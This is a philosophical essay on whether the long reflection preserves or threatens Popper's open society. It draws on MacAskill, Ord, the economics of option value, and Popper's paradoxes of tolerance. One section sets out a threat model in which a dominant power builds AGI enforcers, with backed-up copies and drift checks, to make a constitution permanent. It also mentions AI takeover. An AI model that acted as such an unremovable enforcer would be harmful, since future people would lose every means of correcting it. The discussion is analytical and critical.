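# Is the long reflection a way of correcting errors or a threat to the open society?

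## The long reflection, lock-in and Popper's open society

The long reflection is a proposed period of centuries or longer in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then put off irreversible choices until it better understands what is worth aiming for. Its defenders say that the delay protects error correction, the ability to discover and change mistaken beliefs, policies and institutions. Its critics also want to protect error correction, but they argue that only a concentrated authority could hold the whole world to the delay, and that nobody would then be able to correct that authority.

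Moral philosophers at Oxford developed the idea of the long reflection in the late 2010s. Both sides of the dispute judge it by the standard of the open society. Karl Popper (1902–1994), writing some seventy years earlier, used that term for a society whose institutions allow criticism and the peaceful removal of rulers and policies.

### A pause for moral inquiry

William MacAskill described the long reflection in two interviews in 2018. He co-founded the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with what they have. In the earlier interview, a January podcast episode titled *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he started from the history of moral beliefs. Past societies confidently held views that now look abominable, and even Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended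 slavery. MacAskill argued that people alive today very probably make similarly serious mistakes.

He wanted a goal that people with very different values could share, and he proposed a society in which extinction risk has fallen to almost nothing and technology, intelligence and knowledge of the world far exceed today's. Humanity would then spend tens of thousands of years working on the question of what is valuable, without moving to the stars or building civilization to any one design. He pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating the question for 10,000 years.

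MacAskill wanted "as little locked in as possible" during the long reflection, including the choice of a method for moral inquiry (transcript quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). But he welcomed changes that look good on nearly any moral view, such as better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more cooperation. The inquiry need not end in agreement either. If some disputes proved unresolvable, he suggested, one part of civilization could pursue art and flourishing while other parts pursued states of bliss.

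The second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, dealt mainly with AI. MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have true answers. AI systems could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, but people would make the judgments or hand them over only gradually.

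The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed at the end of July 2025, put the idea on its research agenda in the form of a question. The agenda, which MichaelA also quotes, describes a long period in which civilization "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value", perhaps with improved cognitive abilities. Such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, for instance whether to spread to the stars. The agenda then asks whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that calls for one, and how anybody should implement it. MacAskill said in both interviews that the set-up needed much more work. Who would organise the reflection, and what would happen to people who declined to wait, were therefore open matters from the beginning. (He has since treated the long reflection as one version of a wider idea,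 viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future.)

Proposals for its length differ by a factor of several thousand. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, collects them: "centuries (or more)" from the philosopher Toby Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the institute's agenda, "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in the second interview. MacAskill reached his figures by comparing the pause with the whole of the future, not by estimating how long moral inquiry takes. If humanity may last for billions of years, then 10,000 years is next to nothing, like the time a sensible person spends thinking before choosing a career. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, joked that the career decision deserved at least 0.1% of the whole time, which for a billion years is a million years. For the people living through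 it, though, even the shortest version would last longer than a lifetime, and 10,000 years is about twice the span of written history.

### Existential security and Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity proceed in three phases: reach existential security, carry out the long reflection, and then achieve its potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum with long extracts from the book, shows how much this definition depends on the risk staying low.

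Suppose humanity brought the risk down to 1% per century and kept it there. On average it would then survive another 100 centuries, which by Ord's reckoning is only 5% of the time it has survived already. A constant risk, however small, will in the end catch up with a civilization that lasts long enough. Now suppose that the risk also falls by a tenth with each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These percentages add up to only 10, however many centuries pass, and the chance of surviving all of them is

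99% × 99.1% × 99.19% × … ≈ 90.46%.

Ord asks for a risk that keeps falling and thinks zero risk is impossible, whereas MacAskill spoke in 2018 of reducing extinction risk "basically to zero". The forum summary adds that a constant risk would also be enough if it were small enough. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would total about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, from protecting it, which means setting up lasting safeguards. These safeguards would involve major changes to norms and institutions. They would guard against unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction and collapse, since Ord also counts such a dystopia as an existential catastrophe. On Ord's scheme, humanity would therefore enter the long reflection with durable protective institutions in place and the worst kinds of permanent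 misrule already unlikely.

### What counts as lock-in

Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) prefer a test based on probabilities before and after an event. The event counts as lock-in if an important feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain before it and much less uncertain after it, with far fewer outcomes keeping more than a trivial probability.

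For example, the test could be applied to a town that owns a meadow on its outskirts. Before the council decides what to do with the land, it might be a park, a farm or a housing estate in fifty years. Once three hundred families have bought houses there, hardly any other outcome is likely. A later council could still buy the families out and pull the houses down, but the test measures how probable such a change is, and this one is very improbable.

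Human extinction is the plainest example of lock-in at the scale of a civilization. Finnveden and his co-authors give a less obvious one. If many independent groups sent waves of settlers into space in different directions, worldwide coordination could become permanently infeasible, even though no group had imposed its values on any other. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They argue that artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years.

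The probabilities in the test cannot be anyone's private hunches, because then lock-in would come and go with people's moods. The paper instead uses the probabilities of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours and knows how they tend to go, but who still treats things like the weather as random. It avoids Ord's wording, "almost impossible to change", for the practical reason that one must then say for whom change is almost impossible. This is hard if the society contains beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes, since it is unclear whether they have the option of changing course if they would never want to.

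The paper admits that the test does not distinguish between a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess permanently and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it will probably not change its mind, though it remains willing to. Many people would call only the first a disaster.

Lock-in is also different from an irreversible act, which is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Burning a letter is irreversible but locks in nothing important. A society's values can also lock in without any single decisive act, settling over hundreds of years as people grow steadily more confident of them. Finnveden and his co-authors mention the long reflection as one form this gradual process could take if all of humanity shared in the decisions, but they add that it could also happen with a small group in charge.

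### Popper's question about rulers

Popper decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1945) on the day in March 1938 when he heard that his native Austria had been invaded, and he worked on it in New Zealand into 1943. The book traces totalitarian thinking back to Plato. Popper calls a society closed if it is tribal or collectivist and its members do not clearly distinguish its customs from the laws of nature, so that taboo settles most questions about how to live. In an open society, individuals face personal decisions and can argue about whether a custom or a law ought to change. *The Open Society*, a summary of the book from UCL's digital press, says that a society can learn from criticism only if it tolerates people who hold different views and live in different ways.

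The book's central political argument is in chapter 7. Plato asked who should rule the state, and Popper thinks that this question has confused political philosophy ever since. People answer it by naming a group that sounds fit to rule: the wisest, the best, the people, the industrial workers. They then discuss how to find or train such rulers, and overlook the likelihood that the actual ones will be mediocre or worse. Popper starts from that likelihood and asks how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

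Popper thinks the old question of who should rule assumes that political power is essentially unchecked, so that all we can discuss is who should hold it. He replies that no power has ever been unchecked. Even the strongest tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen, and has to make concessions to them. Since rulers always depend on other people, it makes sense to try to balance their power deliberately against other powers. Popper also argues that every theory of unchecked power runs into paradoxes, as when a free people votes for a tyrant.

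The new question leads Popper to sort governments into two types. The ruled can remove the first type without bloodshed, for example through a general election, and established traditions make it hard for those in office to destroy the means of removing them. The ruled can remove the second type only through a successful revolution, so in most cases they cannot remove it at all. Popper calls the first type democracy and the second tyranny, and says he would not mind if someone swapped the labels.

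This tests whether a government can be removed, not whether its policies are good or the majority is right. Popper says he would rather accept a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people can work peacefully to change it, than submit to a tyranny "however wise or benevolent". Popper (1988) repeats the point in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, writing that the goodness of democracy may be doubtful but the evil of dictatorship is certain, and that even a benevolent dictator takes away everyone else's responsibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he valued liberal democracies mainly for individual freedom and for their ability to correct themselves peacefully over time, and regarded their prosperity as a bonus.

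Popper especially doubted that institutions could choose the wise. He thought an authority that selects future intellectual leaders will tend to pick people who respond to its influence and screen out those who doubt or resist it, even though intellectual excellence consists in that kind of independence. He also did not expect democratic institutions to supply wisdom. They allow people to reform their institutions without violence, but whether people reason well while doing so is up to them.

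### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

In chapter 9 Popper turns from rulers to methods of reform. What he calls utopian engineering rests on the argument that rational action needs an aim, so a rational politics must settle its ultimate aim and draw up a blueprint of the ideal society before acting. Popper recommends piecemeal engineering, in which reformers look for the greatest and most urgent evils and fight them one at a time. These reformers may well have an ideal society in mind, but their reforms do not depend on it.

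Popper argues that people can agree more easily on relieving suffering than on a plan for an entire society, which hardly anyone can judge. People who suffer can say so, and others can see that they would not like to change places with them. He also argues that if a health insurance scheme or a new arbitration court goes wrong, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. The reformer also learns from the mistake, because only one institution has changed. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper says engineers can design a whole factory only because they draw on a long history of small corrections to earlier machines, and no comparable experience exists for whole societies.

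The utopian method also makes its own mistakes harder to discover. Rebuilding a society takes a strong central government and causes a great deal of inconvenience, so the government has to ignore many complaints, and in suppressing the unreasonable ones it will suppress reasonable ones too. The work also takes a generation or more. Ideals change in that time, and the first planners' successors may find that the steps already taken lead away from what they now want. Popper thinks that only a belief in one unchanging ideal and a rational method for discovering it could rescue the approach, and he denies that any such method exists. Without one, utopians who disagree about the goal will end up using force.

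The long reflection only partly fits either description. Like utopians, its proponents want to understand ultimate aims before taking the largest steps, and Popper warned that the search for an ideal can easily become an excuse for repeatedly postponing action. But the proponents have no blueprint, and they want the delay largely to prevent anyone from imposing one too early.

Popper would not have considered the long reflection utopian just because it is worldwide. He thought that using institutions to prevent armed aggression between states, which many people dismissed as a dream, was "not even a very difficult problem". He objected to remaking society as a whole, which would have consequences far beyond what people have been able to learn from experience.

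## The defenders' case: postponing irreversible choices keeps mistakes correctable

When one of Popper's piecemeal reforms goes wrong, people suffer, they complain, and a later government can repair the damage. Defenders of the long reflection worry about mistakes that escape this process, because almost nobody recognises them until it is too late to undo them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Earlier generations were confident of moral views that now look abominable.
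2. People alive today are probably making errors just as serious.
3. Further thought and discussion would correct some of these errors.
4. Some choices that humanity may soon face would make the errors of whoever takes them permanent.
5. Humanity should therefore put off such choices while it goes on learning.

### Moral error and moral progress

Aristotle's example suggests that even careful and decent people cannot trust their own moral conclusions, because moral errors do not come only from carelessness or bad character. According to MacAskill, Aristotle accepted slavery for a considered reason, which was that he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. In the 2018 interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill concludes that people should put a lot of weight on "moral option value" by doing more research into what is right and keeping enough choices open to use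 the results.

Wiblin asked whether this meant handing entire planets over to academic philosophers. MacAskill granted that the conclusion sounds self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but said that anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises, such as the claim that moral philosophy can make at least some progress.

Some people reject that premise and think that moral opinions change over time without getting better, so our descendants' verdicts will deserve no more authority than ours. This view makes it hard to say that Aristotle was wrong about slavery and not merely different from us. But the defenders' argument does not need objective moral truths. It works if people who had thought for longer, heard more objections and learned more facts would give up some of their present aims by their own standards.

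Ord turned the conclusion into a guiding principle of minimising lock-in. He allowed for exceptions because some options destroy others, the clearest case being humanity's option of deliberately ending its own existence. One response would be to lock in only the minimising of lock-in, but Ord preferred to make the most destructive options slow to choose or subject to a large supermajority, as constitutions often do with certain changes. He thought humanity would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step, but would not have to finish its moral inquiry first. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would carry on in the meantime. His model was the Renaissance, an intellectual project that took centuries while people continued to farm and trade.

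Keeping options open is not a neutral policy, though. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book on longtermism, Stein points out that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones. Future generations may regret the open society MacAskill wants to leave them, but Stein still considers leaving it to them the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. A devout community that regards doubt as a sin would disagree, and a defender of the long reflection has to tell its members that they too may be mistaken.

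### How correction could come to an end

Rulers have often tried to make their views permanent, and so far they have mostly failed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Mass. She died a few years later, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Defenders of the long reflection therefore need to explain why anyone should expect the next attempt to last.

MacAskill answers this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. People who wanted to control the future have never been able to, because they died, could not determine the next generation's values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably pursue their goals afterwards. He thinks new technology could remove all of these limits. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a single slot,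 and past upheaval may likewise be a poor guide to how history will settle.

The most detailed mechanism for making a choice permanent, which MacAskill takes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). A power that dominated the world and wanted to make its constitution permanent could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and put the AGI in charge of the machines that do the work of soldiers and police. It could store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that newer systems had not drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle a dispute about the US Constitution, instead of asking judges what the text means. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could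 verify what the other's machines would do.

Immortality would remove another limit on how long a dictatorship can last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. Drugs that stopped ageing would also let the first people to hold great power keep it, along with the values they started with.

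People who could design their successors would not need to live forever to preserve their values. Most new minds may be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would more likely support the regime sincerely than secretly hate it, because someone had designed them to support it. The regime would not need to spy on them. A free society could make a similar mistake with good intentions, by giving each new generation the moral views that prevailed at the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing one's successors would stop it.

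People may also become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself so certain that no later evidence would change his mind. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they would never tolerate a view their community considers repugnant. Some preferences would also be self-sustaining, since someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to go on wanting to obey, has no motive to undo the choice.

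The last mechanism is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented all the major technologies. Inventions have repeatedly upset established powers, and after that point there would be no more of them. Better forecasting would save rulers from blunders, and better engineering would protect them from the floods and epidemics that have brought down earlier regimes. (MacAskill also discusses the division of space among its first settlers, and what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a short hold on power buys time to secure a longer one.)

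Popper argued that no power has ever been unchecked, because even a tyrant needs henchmen. These mechanisms could remove that check, since a Stalin whose police were copies of himself would depend on nobody who might refuse an order. Popper also relied on complaints to reveal what a government was doing wrong, but citizens designed to be content would not complain. If MacAskill is right, the safeguards of the open society depend partly on facts about human beings that technology could change.

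MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen, but he expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases this estimate on judgment rather than a model. The mechanisms rest on arguments about what certain technologies would permit, and some of those technologies may never exist. The permanent treaty, for instance, depends on people learning to read an AI system's internal workings well enough to be sure of its loyalties. But the defenders need only one of the mechanisms to work. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) cite the possible lock-in of values, institutions and distributions of power as a reason not to make preventing existential catastrophe humanity's overwhelming priority.

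### What economists proved about waiting

In the 1970s economists worked out when it makes sense to delay an irreversible choice, although they were studying forests rather than whole civilizations. In the first paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs will in certain important cases reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project somewhat. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and treats the averages as certain will choose irreversible projects too often. This is true even if the planner is indifferent to risk, so the case for waiting does not depend on risk aversion.

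The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the reasoning with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the farmland would yield but not what the forest is worth, perhaps because nobody has studied the genes of its species. It can keep the forest for now and decide later. Keeping the forest at first and clearing it later is worth 140 whatever the government learns. Keeping it throughout is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be much less valuable. A government that waits to find out will therefore get 320 or 140, while one that has promised to preserve the forest for ever will get 320 or 60.

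Waiting is therefore better than a permanent commitment to preservation, and sometimes better than immediate clearance. Economists call the gain in expected benefit from waiting, compared with the better of the two immediate commitments, quasi-option value. For the long reflection, option value supports postponing a choice until people know more, but not forbidding it permanently.

The general result, known as the irreversibility effect, is easy to overstate. Suppose two planners face the same uncertain project, and one expects better information before the next decision. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) says the effect holds if the planner who expects to learn more makes a first choice at least as flexible as the other's. This definition only compares the two planners, and if the project is good enough, both should go ahead at once.

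Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing projects and for benefits that rise in proportion to a project's size. Later economists concluded that it often fails in more complicated cases. Narain and colleagues argue that these economists mistook conditions that guarantee the effect for conditions it requires. Narain and colleagues did find two real exceptions, which they consider probably unimportant in practice. According to an abstract published by the research institute Resources for the Future, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits between periods.

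Estimates of how much option value matters vary widely. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more averaged over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. The defenders have a proof that information can make delay worthwhile, but they can'tgauge how much delay is worth in their case, because nobody can run such a survey on the long-run future of humanity.

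### A project worth 20 today

A small calculation shows how good the information has to be. Suppose that an irreversible project is equally likely to be worth +100 or −60. Going ahead today is then worth 20 on average. Alternatively, people could wait for a report on whether the project is good or bad, which is correct with probability *q*. If they proceed only after a favourable report, the plan is worth

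½ × *q* × 100 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × 60 = 80*q* − 30.

They may also ignore the report and go ahead, which is still worth 20. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of 20 and 80*q* − 30, and it beats acting now only if *q* is greater than 0.625.

Information has option value only if it could change what somebody does, so a report that is right 60% of the time is useless here. Even after an unfavourable report of that quality, the project has a 40% chance of being worth 100 and a 60% chance of being worth −60, for an average of +4. People would go ahead whatever the report said, so there would be no point in waiting for it.

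Acting now is worth 20 in every row of the table. If the delay itself reduces the value of waiting by 10, the report has to be right more than 75% of the time for waiting to be worth more than acting now.

| Accuracy of the report | Value of waiting if delay is free | Value of waiting if delay costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 26 | 16 |
| 80% | 34 | 24 |
| 90% | 42 | 32 |
| 100% | 50 | 40 |

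Even a perfect report adds only 30 to the value of acting now, so a delay that loses more than 30 can't be worthwhile. When MacAskill compares 10,000 years with the billions that may follow, he is in effect claiming that delay would lose very little and a mistake could lose an enormous amount. If he is right, a much less accurate report would justify the delay, though it would still have to be accurate enough to stop a project that people would otherwise have started.

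### Learning what one values

In the forest example, the government knows what it wants but is uncertain about the facts. The long reflection is supposed to help with uncertainty about what is worth wanting. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a result for this kind of uncertainty.

They model reflection as drawing finer distinctions between possible actions. A couple planning to move to the country might value the move at 10. If they stop to think, they will distinguish a village near their friends from a remote farm. They expect one to be worth 14 to them and the other 6, but they don't yet know which. If they moved without thinking, they would be equally likely to end up in either place, for an average of 10, whereas thinking first lets them choose the one worth 14.

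The proof generalises this example. Let the two versions of an act have values *u*₁ and *u*₂, and let *p* be the probability that someone who did not distinguish them would end up with the version worth *u*₁. Then

max(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≥ *p* × *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *u*₂,

and if *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only when both versions have the same value. The theorem needs two main assumptions. The present value that people place on the act must equal the value they expect to place on it after reflection, which rules out anyone who already foresees being disappointed. They must also think it possible that the versions differ in value. Given these assumptions, reflection that costs nothing has a strictly positive expected value.

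A second theorem covers reflection that has a cost. The rule is to continue as long as the next round is worth at least its cost. Suppose the couple expect the first round of thinking to be worth 8, and each later round half as much as the one before. If each round costs 3, they should stop after two, with a net gain of 6, because the third would be worth only 2. Whether the rule favours 10,000 years of reflection over a weekend depends on the values and costs assigned to each round, and these depend on whose costs count.

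London and Mohseni also extend the argument to people in conflict. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think they must either fight over it or cut it in half. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can be satisfied. In their bargaining model, two people gain in expectation from drawing such distinctions, and they gain most when their preferences differ most. This fits MacAskill's hope that people with different ideals might settle on a compromise. The result fails if the parties are certain that any gain to one must be a loss to the other, as in poker. Followers of two creeds who each insisted on converting everybody might be in that position.

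However, the theorem covers less than the defenders' argument requires. London and Mohseni say they model people who specify more precisely what they already care about, not people whose preferences change. A slaveholder who comes to see that slaves' interests matter as much as his own might be applying a principle he had always accepted, or he might be acquiring a new one. The theorem applies only if he already accepted the principle, and many of the moral changes the defenders cite probably involved, at least in part, acquiring new principles.

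### Someone has to learn, and someone has to act

All of these calculations assume that waiting will bring knowledge. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The value of waiting also depends on how the knowledge arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some moral knowledge may come that way, as people think of new arguments. But people also learn how a way of life works by living it, and Popper thought reformers learn about institutions by changing them and seeing what happens. A pause broad enough to stop such trials would also stop some of the learning that is supposed to justify it.

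Delay can also cause harm that is hard to reverse. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting often reduces an action's benefits gradually, and sometimes removes the chance to act. For example, a government that postpones spending on emission cuts keeps its money and may learn more about the science, but the planet goes on warming and some of the damage will be permanent. Both acting and waiting close off options here, so the instruction to avoid irreversible choices does not settle what to do.

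Someone must also be able and willing to act on what people learn. In the example above, with a report that is right 90% of the time and a delay that reduces the value by 10, waiting is worth 32 and acting now is worth 20. If the people in charge when the report arrives may ignore it and go ahead, waiting is better only if the chance that they will act on the report is above about 45%. A more accurate report lowers this threshold, but even with a perfect report the chance must be above 33%.

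Lukas Gloor, a researcher who works on reducing future suffering, based an objection on this assumption in 2018. Gloor was replying to people who used option value to argue that preventing human extinction should be a top priority even for those who care mainly about preventing terrible futures. They argued that if humanity survives, our descendants will know more than we do. If our descendants conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can act on that, for instance by choosing not to settle space.

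Gloor replied, in the passage MichaelA reproduces, that this assumes wise and modest altruists will control the future, in which case humanity has already avoided most of the bad futures. Terrible outcomes are much more likely to happen because events accidentally pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control, and in those futures nobody will use the option well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a later forum post, quotes a similar argument that indifferent or malicious agents would make worse decisions about space than people could now, so leaving the choice to them offers no protection.

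Gloor gave option value some weight. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and careful people could then reduce it. Our descendants might also discover something that changes how we should think about such risks, for example that failing to act causes more harm than we supposed. And if many people came to believe, after long reflection, that very good futures matter a great deal, this might be a sign that the future would go well. Gloor thought these points raise the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", but not enough to make it a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to the view that good futures matter so much.

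Gloor objects to an argument for survival, and a defender of the long reflection can accept most of the objection. Ord already wanted protection against permanent dystopia to be in place before the reflection began. But option value is only a reason for thoughtful people to delay an irreversible choice if they are in charge, and it is no evidence that they will be. Gloor also suspects that people can do more about the most pressing risks now than they could later.

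### Viatopia and the limits of piecemeal reform

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill restated his position as a case for viatopia, his wider idea of a society on track for a near-best future. Humanity could put itself in a good position without knowing where it will end up, as a teenager does by getting a good education before choosing a career. MacAskill no longer assumes that the reflection has to take many years, because AI systems far more capable than people might be able to do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

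The newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome here means one better than 99.99% of the possibilities, as a well-informed observer would judge them today. So a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a future worth nothing would qualify.

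MacAskill rejects utopianism for much the same reasons as Popper. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have described perfect societies that look dreadful to later generations, and he expects the same would be true of any we designed today. He proposes instead that society should obtain things useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

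*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises a February 2026 interview in which MacAskill compared this to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation instead of a particular result. He also said that power should be widely distributed, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and people with total power seldom face the disagreement that might improve their views. MacAskill therefore shares Popper's distrust of wise rulers and does not expect a reflective dictator to be a good substitute for open debate across society.

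MacAskill disagrees with Popper about piecemeal engineering, which he describes as taking no larger view of where society should go. He sees much to be said for this method, but thinks the arrival of AI systems far beyond human ability will create too many huge problems at once. One question is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and spend the time becoming wiser and more secure. MacAskill says piecemeal reform cannot help with this choice, or may encourage people to take short-term gains at the expense of the long term. He compares it to always walking uphill, which may take you to the top of the wrong hill.

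This criticism is a little unfair to Popper, who told reformers to set priorities by starting with the greatest and most urgent evils. It applies better to the evidence he wanted them to use, which comes from people who are suffering and can say so. Nobody is suffering yet from a constitution that machines will make unchangeable in thirty years, and if those machines also design the citizens, perhaps nobody will ever complain. Even so, a follower of Popper would have a good reason to oppose such a constitution, since piecemeal reformers want to be able to reverse whatever they do.

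One commenter on the essay asked which actions piecemeal reformers and MacAskill would disagree about, since the reformers would presumably also want abundance, knowledge and protection from catastrophe. MacAskill's own question about AI and disease may be the best example of such a disagreement. Popper's method gives great weight to the complaints of people who are ill now and need a cure, while someone aiming for viatopia might ask them to wait.

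## Do Popper's paradoxes of freedom and tolerance justify forbidding lock-in?

Some people would refuse to wait for the long reflection to end, and its defenders would have to stop them from taking irreversible steps. An open society needs a good reason to stop people from doing what they want, and Popper may have supplied one. He argued that freedom, tolerance and majority rule each destroy themselves if nothing limits them. Lock-in looks like an extreme case of this, and if it is, a society could forbid it to protect freedom.

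### Principles that permit their own abolition

Popper set out three paradoxes in a note to chapter 7 of his book, which *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* (Popper, 1945) reprints. The paradox of freedom is that if nothing restrains anybody, bullies are free to enslave the meek, and most people end up with very little freedom. Later in the book, Popper argued that people with food to spare can also force the starving, without violence, into a servitude they accept "freely". He therefore wanted the state to protect the economically weak as well as the physically weak.

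The paradox of tolerance is that if a society tolerates even people who want to destroy it, and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy it and tolerance with it. The paradox of democracy is that a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Popper thought that every theory of sovereignty, which gives somebody unlimited authority, faces a similar problem. If all power belongs to the wisest person, for example, they might in their wisdom decide that the most virtuous person should rule instead, and the most virtuous person might hand power to the majority.

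James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, two academics quoted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), connect the paradox of democracy with the German parliament's vote in March 1933 to hand power to Hitler's cabinet. The example is imperfect. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and they relied heavily on force to win this vote. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber while the others voted.

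In all three paradoxes, people adopt a rule that permits every act of a certain kind, and one of those acts would end the rule. The problem is practical, because people who want freedom or democracy to last cannot also permit everything. It is not a logical contradiction, since a country can be a democracy until the day it elects a tyrant.

Popper thought people could easily avoid the paradoxes by limiting their demands to a government that tolerates everyone willing to return the favour, and that the public can control and hold to account. He thought the best way to control such a government, though not an infallible one, was some form of majority vote together with institutions that keep the public well informed.

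### Force as a last resort

Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to silence people with intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he wanted society to claim the right to use force against them if necessary, because they might refuse to argue. They might forbid their followers to listen to arguments, or teach them to reply with fists and pistols.

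Popper's reason for tolerance was close to the defenders' reason for a long reflection. In a passage quoted by the New Zealand website Open Inquiry, he links rationalism to the idea that everybody can make mistakes, so "the other fellow has a right to be heard".

Readers disagree about how far the right to use force extends. Kierstead and Johnston, in a passage reproduced in China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies*, say that Popper objected to shutting down debate by force and was open to all sorts of ideas, including ones that some people consider intolerant. The political scientist Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, also denies that Popper advocated censorship. These readings fit most of Popper's note, but he went on to say that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like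 incitement to murder. Such a law would apply to some people who had only made speeches.

*Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, by the philosopher Godfrey-Smith, quotes a more exact test from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls says that members of an intolerant sect have no grounds for complaint if others deny them equal liberty, because people may complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But he says the majority may restrict the sect's freedom only when they believe, "sincerely and with reason", that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

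### Mill's slave and the unchangeable constitution

Suppose a government plans to hand the enforcement of its constitution to machines that nobody will be able to switch off or reprogram, and the plan would easily win a referendum. Defenders of the long reflection could argue that an open society lets people make choices partly so that they can choose again when they learn more. This choice would prevent everyone from ever choosing again, so on this view society may forbid it for the same reason that it forbids bullies to enslave the meek.

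John Stuart Mill used a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He defended people's right to make their own mistakes, but not to sell themselves into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require" that someone "should be free not to be free". He thought we should leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it in a single act.

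In one way the argument against the unchangeable constitution is stronger than Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. A critic could call it paternalistic to stop a man from selling himself, since he binds nobody else. But a generation that makes its constitution permanent also binds people who are not yet born and have agreed to nothing, so one can object on their behalf.

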